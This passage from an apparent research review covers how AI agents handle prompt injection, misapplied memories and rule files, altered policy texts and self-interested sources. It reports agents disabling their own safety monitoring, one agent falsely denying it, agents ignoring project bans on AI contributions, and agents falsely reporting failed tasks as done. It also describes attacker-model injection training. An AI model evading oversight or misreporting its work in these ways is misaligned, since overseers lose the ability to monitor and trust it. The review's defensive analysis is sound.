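The rows don't add up to 100% because a model could both translate a planted question and answer it, or do neither. SecAlign preserved the text far more often than DefensiveTokens, though the two would score almost the same on a test of attacks alone.

The undefended models score high on fidelity partly because the definition gives full credit to a model that translates a planted question and also obeys it. SecAlign processed more of the planted text than the undefended model did. The trade-off is therefore milder than it looks from the headline figures, although every defence made the model ignore more.

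Customers' emails are full of sentences that look like instructions, such as "please check that date again". An agent that skipped them would be secure against many attacks and would also miss the correction about the coffee machine. How much of this a business should tolerate depends on what each mistake costs. Let α be the probability that a passage is harmful, C_sec the cost of processing a harmful passage and C_fid the cost of dropping a harmless one. If those are the only choices, Hermon and colleagues show that dropping the passage is better when

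α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

Suppose a wrongful refund costs the shop 240 pounds, and wrongly dropping a harmless passage costs 10 pounds of a colleague's time. The agent should then drop any passage with more than a 4% chance of being harmful. If the same model only translates emails, and obeying a planted command costs 1 pound, the threshold rises to 91%, so no single threshold suits both jobs. Often it is better to keep the passage as information without letting it control the payment than to drop it or obey it.

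Training can make a model more likely to process planted text. Hermon and colleagues further trained the SecAlign version of Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers that ranked processing the text above ignoring it, and ignoring it above obeying it. The examples covered counting, listing and translating, but not editing. On editing tasks, the share of planted text that the model processed rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, and it obeyed less than 1%. Much of the model's earlier failure to process planted text evidently came from what the SecAlign training had rewarded. The planted questions were fixed in advance, so it is unclear whether the improvement would hold against attackers who adapt.

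### Training against an attacker that learns

OpenAI has since scaled up its training. Its *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that learns alongside a group of defenders. The attacker earns a reward for a successful injection. The defenders earn theirs for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so an agent that stopped work at every suspicious sentence would earn no reward.

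In scenarios unlike those in its training, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also got a real vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. It failed on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive through content such as emails and web pages, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

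OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports failure rates of 0.01% on direct attacks and 0.21% on indirect ones. It also reports less over-refusal than in earlier models, so the extra robustness doesn't seem to come from refusing more.

The security company Gray Swan got less reassuring results than OpenAI when it used 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures are averages over single attempts by an attacker closely related to the one used in training. A figure like Gray Swan's is more useful for planning when a shop's customers can try again as often as they like.

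### What this training leaves out

This training teaches a model which source to follow when instructions conflict. The checking code in a task like those of Guo and colleagues would give full marks to an agent that enforced a developer's typing error, such as "3 days" instead of "30 days". The agent gets no reward for suspecting a mistake and asking about it.

IH-Challenge also lacks true corrections from junior sources. Each junior message is either an attempt to break the senior rule or a harmless request that the model should fulfil. The customer's correction of the delivery date is neither, so an agent could score perfectly on following the ranking and still insist on 4 March. If the training has also made the agent warier of users in general, it might insist more firmly than before. Guo and colleagues did not test for this side effect.

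Developers could train for this in much the same way. They would need cases in which equally confident customers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and the order record shows which. Code can compare two dates as easily as it can look for the word "kiwi". It is much harder to write a program that detects when a developer's rule is a mistake, since a three-day refund period could be a typing error or a strict policy the shop intended.

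## Judging whether a principle applies to the task

The gift-card note in the support agent's memory is genuine and accurate, but it doesn't apply to the coffee machine. An agent could follow the ranking perfectly and know where every text came from and still miss this, because neither ability involves working out which cases a rule covers.

Defences against attacks are little help here because they look for a hostile sender or a suspicious sentence. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) separated requests that merely fall outside an agent's job from malicious ones, and tested how well a detector could sort 887 examples. Given only the agent's ordinary configuration, the detector had an F1 score of 8% on out-of-scope requests. Given a structured statement of the agent's purpose and limits, it scored 76%. F1 combines the share of out-of-scope requests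 the detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The study tested requests, not stored rules, but the difficulty is similar, because an irrelevant rule looks normal and the agent needs to know its own scope to recognise it.

Such rules usually come from lessons the model stored after earlier mistakes, from project-wide rule files, or from standing instructions for another task.

### Lessons from earlier mistakes

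Researchers had models writing their own principles by early 2024. In a method called LEAP, which Zhang, Madaan and colleagues (2024) described in *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes*, the model learns from a handful of worked examples:

1. The model answers each example 15 times, with some randomness, so that some answers are wrong.
2. It sees each wrong answer next to the right one and explains how to avoid the mistake.
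3. It condenses these explanations into about five general principles, such as rounding only at the end of a calculation.
4. The principles go into the prompt for every new question of the same kind.

LEAP raised GPT-4's accuracy by 7.5 points on DROP, a reading test that involves arithmetic, but by less than a point on school mathematics. On HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts, Gemini Pro scored 28.3% without LEAP and at most 25.5% with it. The researchers thought Gemini's principles were correct and useful, but too closely tied to the examples they came from.

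All the questions in those tests belonged to the same task as the examples. Agents now carry notes and scripts from one task to the next, so they also have to decide when a lesson applies, and the lesson may no longer include the conditions for using it. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes an agent that turned "go back before a new search" into "always go back from a results page". Another lesson was to stop troubleshooting and escalate after three failed explanations, even when repairs were still possible.

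*MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined how often memory does harm, using 76 programming tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A review of failed attempts by agents with five different memory systems found 115 in which a memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. Most often, the agent had applied an old solution to the wrong component or at the wrong stage. *STRATA* (2026) describes a more extreme case from simulated science tasks. The agent retrieved a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal, followed it word for word and scored −100 on a task that an agent without memory solved.

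A lesson can also stop applying because the world has changed. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task with a calendar, task list or mail service, then a second task of the same kind. In some runs, they silently changed one detail of the service between the tasks. For example, priority 4 might be described as the highest in the first request, but by the second request the highest was 1. The documentation stated only that priorities run from 1 to 4.

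| Experience before the second task | Success on the second task |
| --- | --- |
| None | 63% |
| Still valid | 100% |
| Out of date | 23% |

So the same kind of lesson made agents perform much better or much worse, depending on whether it still held. Even with complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, but agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in only 26–49%, because they hardly ever looked anything up. In 347 of their 348 failures, they told the user that the task was done. Their success rate fell from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten.

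The services were small and artificial, and they accepted outdated requests without an error message, where many real services would have returned one. Still, agents with no memory of the old version had no trouble using the new one. A support agent that had processed a hundred gift-card refunds might be slower than a new agent to notice that the shop had changed the procedure.

### Rule files for a whole project

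Programmers who use AI agents often keep a file of standing rules in the project, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent reads it at the start of every session, whatever the task. The file might describe the project's structure, name the tools to use and list past mistakes to avoid.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents with and without rule files. They used 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from 12 smaller projects whose developers had written their own rule files. Model-written files lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Chance could explain each of these changes, although the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. The model-written files also increased costs by 20–23%, and the developers'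 files by up to 19%.

The agents did act on the files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which cost money without solving more tasks. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, and could rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Most failures came from poor implementation, which a file of project knowledge can't fix. Both evaluations measured whether the code worked, so a rule about naming or formatting could be well worth having without affecting the results.

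Rule files also tend to grow, because adding a rule after a mistake is easy and there is no clear sign of when to remove it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, studied his own project for six weeks while three AI tools edited it daily. The rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. After he cut them by about a third, they immediately began growing again.

He then replayed five past failures with and without the fix for each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the tasks, and in three of those the old failure didn't occur either way. Only one of these three tested whether a written rule was still necessary, and three runs per condition are weak evidence that it wasn't. The fix for the fourth failure, out-of-date counts in the documentation, was an automatic check rather than a written rule. The failure occurred in all three runs without the check and in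 neither of the two completed runs with it.

The fifth task produced an accidental example of a misapplied rule. One of the project's rules required agents to stop and ask before doing non-essential work when a deadline was near. The replay used an old copy of the project, but the agent took the date from the computer's clock, so the old deadlines looked imminent. Sonnet 5.5 interpreted the rule correctly but checked it against the wrong date, and it declined the task in all six runs.

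### Standing instructions from another task

A user who likes jokes and emojis in everyday chat probably doesn't want them in a loan application. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong et al., 2026) tested ten models by giving each the stored preferences of invented users and asking it to write formal messages to recipients such as tax officials and insurers. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. The researchers also tried a prompt that asked the model to apply only suitable preferences.

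| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the prompt | Suitable preferences applied | With the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

Without a prompt asking it to be selective, Gemini applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. One model, explaining a user's rental history, compared it to a salad bar at a doughnut convention. Asking for selectivity helped a great deal and had little downside, so these models could often tell which preferences were suitable but didn't do so by default. Turning on written reasoning was no substitute, because in the two model families where the researchers tried it, models applied more of both the suitable and the unsuitable preferences.

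The influence of an irrelevant memory is harder to notice when it affects settings that users seldom inspect. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested such settings in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. In one scenario, the memory recorded that the user skims novels, and the agent had to choose between quick and comprehensive validation before merging a large product catalogue. Across eight models, such memories shifted 38–83% of the critical settings towards a worse value, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers had refined the scenarios to maximise the drift. When they swapped the memories between scenarios to remove shared vocabulary, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

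Memory software can make the problem worse before the model reads anything. Dabas and colleagues found that it often dropped the personal context and stored the preference as a general directive. If "skims novels" is stored as "prefers speed", even a careful model can't tell that the preference was about novels.

### A relevance check

An agent can check whether a rule applies in three steps:

1. State the rule's conditions. Which cases does it cover, for whom, and until when? If the text doesn't say, look for the original or the purpose behind it.
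2. Compare each condition with the facts of the case, using a source that can settle them.
3. Ask whether the answer would change without the rule.

The last question resembles a test that *Memadapter* (2026) uses to grade models' answers. A memory from another part of the user's life counts as relevant only if it is necessary, it materially improves the answer, or the user asks for it. A rule can change the answer even when it doesn't apply, as a misapplied gift-card note would change the refund. If the answer is the same with or without the rule, the agent can move on. Otherwise the first two steps deserve more care, because a mistake about the rule's scope will affect the answer.

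The gift-card note covers customers who have paid with a gift card. The order record shows a debit card, so the agent should leave the note aside and refer the 240-pound refund without it. It doesn't need to find out whether the note is still current, since even an up-to-date version wouldn't apply. It shouldn't delete the note either. Other customers would need different treatment:

| How the customer paid | Does the condition hold? | What the agent should do |
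| --- | --- | --- |
| Debit card | No | Leave the note aside |
| Gift card | Yes | Propose a refund to the gift card, after checking that the note is current |
| 40 pounds by gift card, 200 by debit card | Unclear | Ask the human colleague how to divide the refund |

The first step fails if a summary has dropped the rule's conditions, so better memory systems store them with the rule. *AgentGuard* (2026) records when a rule applies, what to avoid and what to do instead, and merges two rules only if they govern the same decision under equivalent conditions. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a similar fix. In one puzzle game, the controls reversed between levels, and all three runs of Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level. Two runs then rewrote their scripts to require the direction as an input each time. The third only corrected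 the stored value, and was wrong again when the controls reversed back.

The third step is hard for a model to do by reasoning alone once it has read the rule. For an important action, the software can run the agent twice, once with the rule and once without it, and compare the results. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested his project's rules in much the same way, using 30 replays that took ten minutes and cost about $3.55 in total.

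Where the instruction to check appears also matters. Xu and colleagues tried several additions for agents with out-of-date experience when the documentation was complete.

| Addition | Success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46% |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% |
| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation first | 29% |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% |
| Instruction to check the stored result afterwards | 91% |

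Agents given the system-prompt instruction obeyed it 98% of the time in the first task and 4% in the second. When the documentation was incomplete, the instruction next to the request achieved only 25%, because the documentation didn't contain the answer. Checking the result still achieved 69%, but took more than three times as many model calls as a task with valid experience. A shop could put the relevance check beside each refund request and have the agent confirm afterwards where the money would go.

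Software can also decide which rules the agent sees. The shop's application could load the gift-card note only when the order record shows a gift card. Claude Code already lets developers limit a rule to certain files, although *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that a rule with an unreadable header loads everywhere. A filter that is too narrow will hide a rule the agent needs. Dabas and colleagues tested prompts and relevance filters against misleading memories, and neither fully solved the problem.

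### Routine instructions read as permission

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent had been told not to send messages while it searched a chat history. During a later repair, it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress alerts to the security team. The other agent had to match a reference version while migrating a program. It took that requirement as a reason to remove the program's connection to the monitoring system, then falsely told the user that it hadn't. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026), OpenAI did not consider the incidents its most severe.

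Both instructions were genuine and sensible, and no attacker had planted them, whereas Negev could edit the constitution. The agents applied them too broadly. "Don't send messages" covered only the agent's own messages during a search, and an instruction to match a reference version didn't show whether the security team still wanted its monitoring. In principle, the relevance check would have caught both errors. In the first case the search was over, and in the second the agent would have had no reason to touch the alerts without the instruction.

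It is less certain that the agents would have run the check honestly. In both cases, they considered whether to preserve the safeguards and decided that their instructions allowed them not to. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, roughly that the agents were too intent on finishing the job, but said that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". Calling the cases failures of scope describes the mistake but doesn't explain why the agents made it. The false denial is a separate failure, and misreading an instruction would not excuse it.

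Over-persistence would also fit the results of *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026). The study tested four coding agents on open-source projects, some of which ban AI contributions or reserve a step for a human. Without a reminder, no agent ever held back, and the agents rarely opened the policy file. Even when the researchers quoted the ban to them, three of the four never refused and GPT-5.5 refused at most 10% of the time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't fully explain the results. An over-persistent agent may read permissions broadly and prohibitions narrowly.

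A builder can have an agent treat instructions of unclear scope with the same caution as suspected mistakes. If the agent is unsure whether an instruction lets it remove a safeguard, it should assume that it doesn't, and ask. Where possible, the builder should also keep monitoring out of the agent's reach, so that the agent can't switch it off after misreading an instruction.

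## Checking a principle against what the model already knows

A rule can apply to the case at hand and still be wrong. One way to find out is the coherence checking that Sperber and colleagues described in people. A language model can compare a new rule with what it learned in training and with the rest of its input, such as the developer's policy or an order record. The procedure has four steps:

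1. Recall the relevant fact or rule before relying on the new one.
2. Compare the two.
3. If they can't both hold, state the conflict explicitly.
4. Reject the new text, update the old belief, or ask somebody who can settle the matter.

The customer's correction of the delivery date is easy to check. The order record rules out the agent's earlier reading, so the agent can update its belief without judging the customer's honesty. Most rules are harder to check because the context contains no record that confirms or contradicts them.

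### Dynamic Epistemic Fallback

*Safer Policy Compliance with Dynamic Epistemic Fallback* (Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026) presents a method for cases where the model can recall the correct rule. The task is to decide whether an organisation's handling of personal data complies with a privacy law, but someone has altered the copy of the law in the prompt. Since the genuine text is widely available online, the model probably learned it in training and could detect the change.

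Let P_θ be the version of the law that the model remembers and P̃ the version in the prompt. The comparison can turn out in three ways. The prompt's version may override the remembered one, weaken the model's confidence in it, or conflict with it. Only a conflict triggers vigilance, which the researchers write as a variable E:

E = 1 if the model flags that P̃ and P_θ differ, and 0 otherwise

The model then chooses an action a from {reject, update, distrust}. To reject is to treat the prompt's text as unreliable, to update is to replace the remembered version with it, and to distrust is to treat the sender as unreliable. The researchers want the model to reject. They consider updating dangerous because they assume that the remembered version is correct, and distrust impractical because the model keeps no record of who sent what. The method therefore tries to raise two probabilities:

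Pr(E = 1 | P̃ ≠ P_θ) and Pr(a = reject | E = 1)

It does so with a single sentence added to the prompt, in one of three strengths:

| Cue | What the model should do |
| --- | --- |
| General consistency | Consider whether the policy fits together logically |
| Norm alignment | Consider whether it matches how people usually describe such rules |
| Memory prioritisation | Notice unusual wording or inconsistency, and rely on memory when it occurs |

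Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi tested the cues on passages from the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, and HIPAA, an American health privacy law. Some of their edits weakened the authorisation the law requires, such as by changing "explicit consent" to "at least an informal consent". Others made duties optional, so a company that "shall maintain a record" of its data processing "may optionally maintain" one instead. Three models judged 272 HIPAA cases and 307 GDPR cases. Another model, GPT-5.2, read their reasoning and recorded whether they had identified a problem with the text and whether they had refused to follow it.

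The cues raised detection by an average of 18 percentage points and refusal by 23, but the results varied widely. Without a cue, DeepSeek-R1 detected 89% of one kind of change to the GDPR but refused to follow the altered text in only 3.4% of cases. With the strongest cue, it detected 100% and refused in 83%. If it refused only after detecting a problem, then the probability of refusal given detection, Pr(a = reject | E = 1), rose from about 4% to 83%, so the cue mostly changed the model's response to conflicts it could already detect.

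GPT-5-Mini, by contrast, noticed fewer than 9% of the changes to HIPAA even with the strongest cue. It may have noticed more, because OpenAI releases only summaries of this model's reasoning. Some of the edits were also slight. One changed a rule that written patient consent is optional for certain uses to say that informal consent is optional, which leaves the organisation free to do as it likes either way. Slight edits can't be the whole explanation, because another edit required organisations to hand over health information in legal proceedings without a court order. Still, the altered texts lowered GPT-5-Mini's accuracy on the cases by only 1.7 to 3.6 points.

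The researchers also gave the models unaltered texts, to see whether the cues caused false alarms. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.9% for the GDPR and from 0.8% to 3.3% for HIPAA. The paper describes these differences as insignificant because the effect sizes were below 0.5, but three of the four it reports for detection and refusal exceed that. With only three models, the increases could still be due to chance. Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed. On altered GDPR texts, the cues recovered 6.1 of the 6.9 points that the models had lost on average.

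### Noticing a conflict without acting on it

DeepSeek-R1 may have followed a text it had identified as wrong because the prompt told it to judge each case against the policy provided. A lawyer checking whether a client would comply with a draft amendment would want the model to do this, since an answer based on the old law wouldn't help.

Telling a model which source to use has a large effect on its answers. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models questions together with a sentence that contradicted what they had learned. When the prompt told them to use only the supplied text, they followed that text nearly every time. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, they followed the text in 6–71% of cases, depending on the model.

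The better response to an altered law is often to tell the user that the practice complies with the text supplied but not with the version the model remembers. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi's scheme has a category for such answers but counts them as a form of refusal. The lawyer would probably find them more useful than obedience or refusal, because they point out the conflict and leave the decision to someone who may know why the two versions differ.

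Models also leave false claims unchallenged when nobody has told them to rely on a document. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) wrote questions that presupposed, with varying force, about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. The researchers read 240 of these failures from two models, and in 57% of them the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. It then usually assembled supporting evidence that contained small errors and reached a confident conclusion. The researchers read only failures, so we don't know how often such doubts led to a correct answer, but doubting a claim is evidently not enough to make a model challenge it. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*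 describes the same gap in medicine, where models rarely challenged illogical requests although they had the knowledge to do so. Further training improved this.

Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) offer an explanation from linguistics in *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*. Listeners tend to silently accept what a speaker takes for granted so that the conversation can continue, which linguists call accommodation. If a colleague says that her sister is collecting her at six, you don't ask for proof that she has a sister. The researchers argue that language models accommodate by default and aren't vigilant enough about when to stop. The same things influence models and people, including whether the assumption is the main point of the sentence or background, how it is worded, and how reliable the source seems. Adding the phrase "wait a minute" made models noticeably better at challenging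 harmful beliefs, without many false alarms.

A customer who asks the support agent "Have you lifted the 200-pound limit?" invites it to check. If the customer instead writes "Since you've lifted the limit, please pay me today", the message assumes the limit has been lifted, and the agent is more likely to accept that. *Epistemic Fragility in Large Language Models* (Krastev, Sweatman and colleagues, 2025) also studied how a prompt's framing affects whether models correct misinformation. A tendency to please users probably contributes as well. In a study of personal advice described by Stanford University (2026), models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than people did.

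One remedy is to have the model state its own answer before it reads the new text. In the same experiments, Jeripity Venkata used 450 questions, such as who directed a film, and supplied a false answer in one sentence.

| Model | Followed the false sentence | Followed it after first giving its own answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% |

The second version of the prompt also told the model that a new source disagreed, so some of the improvement may come from that warning. All the supplied answers were false, so the experiment can't show whether committing to an answer would also make a model reject a true correction. The models still accepted the false answer most of the time, though they resisted more on famous subjects than on obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, followed the false sentence 85% of the time for the least-viewed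 subjects on Wikipedia and 54% for the most-viewed. A check against memory is therefore most useful for things that nearly everybody knows.

### When the remembered rule is out of date

The most serious problem with Dynamic Epistemic Fallback is its assumption that each law has a single correct version and that the model remembers it. But laws change, and a genuine amendment conflicts with the old text just as a forgery does.

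The GDPR, for example, exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of their data processing, with some exceptions. In July 2025, the EU's data protection board and supervisor described a proposal to extend this exemption to organisations with fewer than 750 employees, unless the processing is likely to be high-risk (EDPB and EDPS, 2025). EU negotiators reached a provisional deal in June 2026 on Omnibus IV, the package that includes this proposal, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Συμφωνία Συμβουλίου ΕΕ*. In October, member states agreed a negotiating position on other changes to the GDPR (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

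The record-keeping proposal is narrower than the edit that made records optional for every processor, but it changes the same article in the same direction. Suppose the proposal becomes law, and a firm with 600 employees and only low-risk processing asks a model whether it still needs these records. The prompt includes the new text, but the model remembers the old limit of 250 employees. If the model follows the strongest cue, it will trust its memory and wrongly tell the firm that it is breaking the law.

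The low rate of false alarms in the study doesn't show that the model would accept a genuine amendment, because the "correct" texts in that test were the ones it already remembered. A model that refuses to follow an altered text 83% of the time might refuse a genuine amendment about as often, since both differ from its memory in the same way. The researchers didn't test this, but they acknowledge that the method depends on rules that are widely known and rarely change.

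A model can recall an outdated fact even when it has learned the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four models gave the outdated answer in 4–10% of cases where they could produce the newer fact.

 Asking a model what it remembers may therefore return a rule that it has, in a sense, already replaced.

The opposite error is also common, because documents go out of date too. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 real reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, such as treatments that doctors no longer recommend. They gave models a genuine but outdated document on a question that the model had answered correctly without it. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing a single such document. Four open-weight models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, but they also accepted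 many rules that were no longer in force.

A cue to rely on memory would help with those outdated documents but do harm with genuine amendments. The model has to work out which version is in force, and dates alone did little to help. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the reversals and showed models the same old document, dating the question either before or after the rule changed. The models' answers changed only slightly. But when the prompt also gave the date the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did. Smaller models improved less.

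This suggests an easy precaution for anyone who writes amendments. After stating that refunds now run for 30 days from delivery, the shop's developer could add that this replaces the rule that counted from the order and applies to all requests from 20 April onwards. A forger could copy this form, so it helps the agent interpret a genuine amendment but not recognise one.

### Rules that the model has never seen

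The shop's refund policy was never in the model's training data, so the agent has no remembered version of it. The closest equivalent is the original policy in the developer's message. If the agent used that policy in place of P_θ, the developer's amendment and the customer's forged announcement would both give E = 1, so the agent would still have to judge them by their source.

General knowledge doesn't distinguish the amendment from the forgery either. Counting from delivery is common, so the norm-alignment cue probably wouldn't count against the amendment. But it might not count against the forgery, since plenty of shops let their staff pay refunds above 200 pounds. It might well count against a genuine but unusual rule, such as one requiring customers to return coffee machines with the water tank removed. Local rules often look odd to outsiders because they address local difficulties.

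A model may also mistake a claim it can't confirm for a false one. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) compared methods for catching false assumptions in questions. Methods that caught more false assumptions generally also rejected more true ones, mainly because the fact-checking step rejected whatever it couldn't prove. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash without outside documents rejected 93% of the false assumptions but accepted only 33% of the true ones. On simpler factual questions, with web search, it rejected 94% of the false assumptions and accepted 76% of the true ones.

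Even those better figures may not be good enough. Wang and colleagues found false assumptions in about 13% of a sample of 100 real questions. At that rate, a checker with Gemini's best results would be right about 79% of the time, while one that accepted everything would be right 87% of the time. The checker could still be worth using where believing a falsehood does far more harm than doubting a truth. But for a shop with hundreds of local rules, an agent that doubted a quarter of the genuine ones would be useless. If the agent finds nothing for or against a rule, it should treat the coherence check as inconclusive and judge the rule by its source.

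### Evidence that fabricators tailor to the check

A model can also fail when it does know something relevant, if the new text comes with enough apparent support. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, used language models to write false claims based on real news articles, along with fabricated evidence for them. The models revised the evidence repeatedly to remove clear conflicts with well-known facts. Seven models then rated their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. Here are GPT-5's average ratings:

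| Claims | No evidence | Fabricated evidence from an older method | Repeatedly revised evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obvious falsehoods | 1.19 | 1.26 | 2.86 |
| Subtle distortions | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |

The older method's evidence hardly affected GPT-5, and it lowered belief when the distortions were subtle. The revised evidence moved GPT-5 from disbelief to near belief. Across all the models, it raised belief in false claims by an average of 93%. In 29% of cases, the recommendation changed from a cautious one, such as waiting for confirmation, to a riskier one.

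Some of this shift may be reasonable. A model can't remember a news event it never learned about, and several credible reports would normally be a good reason to believe it happened. The human experts recruited by Wan and colleagues also judged 89.5% of the evidence credible. Still, the experiment shows that passing a coherence check is weak evidence of truth when the writer could revise the text against a similar check.

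Checking every statement separately wouldn't solve the problem either. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that truthful evidence can be used to mislead agents. A customer could quote three real cases in which the shop paid large refunds immediately and leave out that a human colleague had approved them all. In Wan and colleagues' own defence, another model first judges whether the evidence is meant to deceive, rather than trying to disprove it, and passes on a warning. This consistently reduced the shift in belief.

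### Which conflicts call for a question

Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi open their paper with an employee who receives a policy update saying that the company no longer requires explicit authorisation to process user data. The employee finds this suspicious and asks the administration. Yet their model can only reject, update or distrust, not ask. Asking is often the best choice, because the model doesn't need to know in advance whether the change is genuine.

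Asking takes time, so it is only sometimes worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the new text isn't genuine, A the cost of following it if it isn't, R the cost of ignoring it if it is, and c the cost of asking. If the answer will be reliable, asking is the cheapest option when

c < p × A and c < (1 − p) × R

Suppose that for the firm with 600 employees, wrongly dropping its records would cost 20,000 pounds, keeping them needlessly would cost 2,000, and a call to its lawyer would cost 50. The model should recommend the call whenever the chance that the text is false is between 0.25% and 97.5%. If each mistake would cost only 20 pounds, it should never recommend the call and just choose the version more likely to be true.

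The right response also depends on what the new text conflicts with and who could settle the matter:

| Conflict | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A factual claim contradicts the agent's reading of a record | Check the record, then accept or reject the claim |
| A copy of a public rule differs from the remembered one | Look up the current official text; failing that, give both results and ask |
| A principal changes its own rule through a channel that others can't write to | Accept the change, unless it looks like a mistake |
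| Someone without authority reports that a principal has changed a rule | Keep the old rule and ask the principal |
| A text demands something that no principal in the conversation may permit | Refuse |

Refusal fits the last case because no answer from the developer could change what the model should do. For example, a model that reads the "testing mode" message from OpenAI's example should refuse whether or not the message is genuine. The developer's answer would matter for the forged refund policy, because the shop is free to raise its limit.

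The agent also has to ask someone who can know the answer. Asking the customer whether the attached document is genuine would achieve little, because an honest customer who had found it on a discount forum would say yes.

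## Estimating a source's motives and reliability

An agent often has nobody to ask. When it compares suppliers or reads product reviews, most of its information comes from people who want it to decide a certain way. Giving advice requires no authority, so a ranking of roles is little help. The agent has to estimate how competent and well-meaning each adviser is, and how much weight to give the advice.

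### Whether models allow for a speaker's incentives

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a guessing game. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate the difference between the number of blue circles and the number of yellow ones. The first player has easier pictures. The second player makes a guess, sees a number from the first player and may then revise the guess. That number is either advice, which the first player may falsify, or the first player's real answer, which the second player has "spied".

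GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their guesses further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further when the two players shared the winnings than when only the better player earned anything. But they were easier to move than people, who shifted 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers. Writing out their reasoning first made the models trust both kinds of information more, and they then shifted more than 60% of the way in three of four cases.

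The second experiment reused the scenarios that Oktar and colleagues had given to people, in which someone with a known incentive recommends a credit card, a house or a medicine. Each language model rated the product after a recommendation, for each of 16 combinations of adviser and incentive. It separately rated how much each adviser cared about the listener and how valuable the incentive was. Wu and colleagues used these last two ratings in Oktar's rational model to calculate how the language model should have rated the product, then compared the result with its actual rating.

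| Model | Correlation with the rational model | Correlation with people's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

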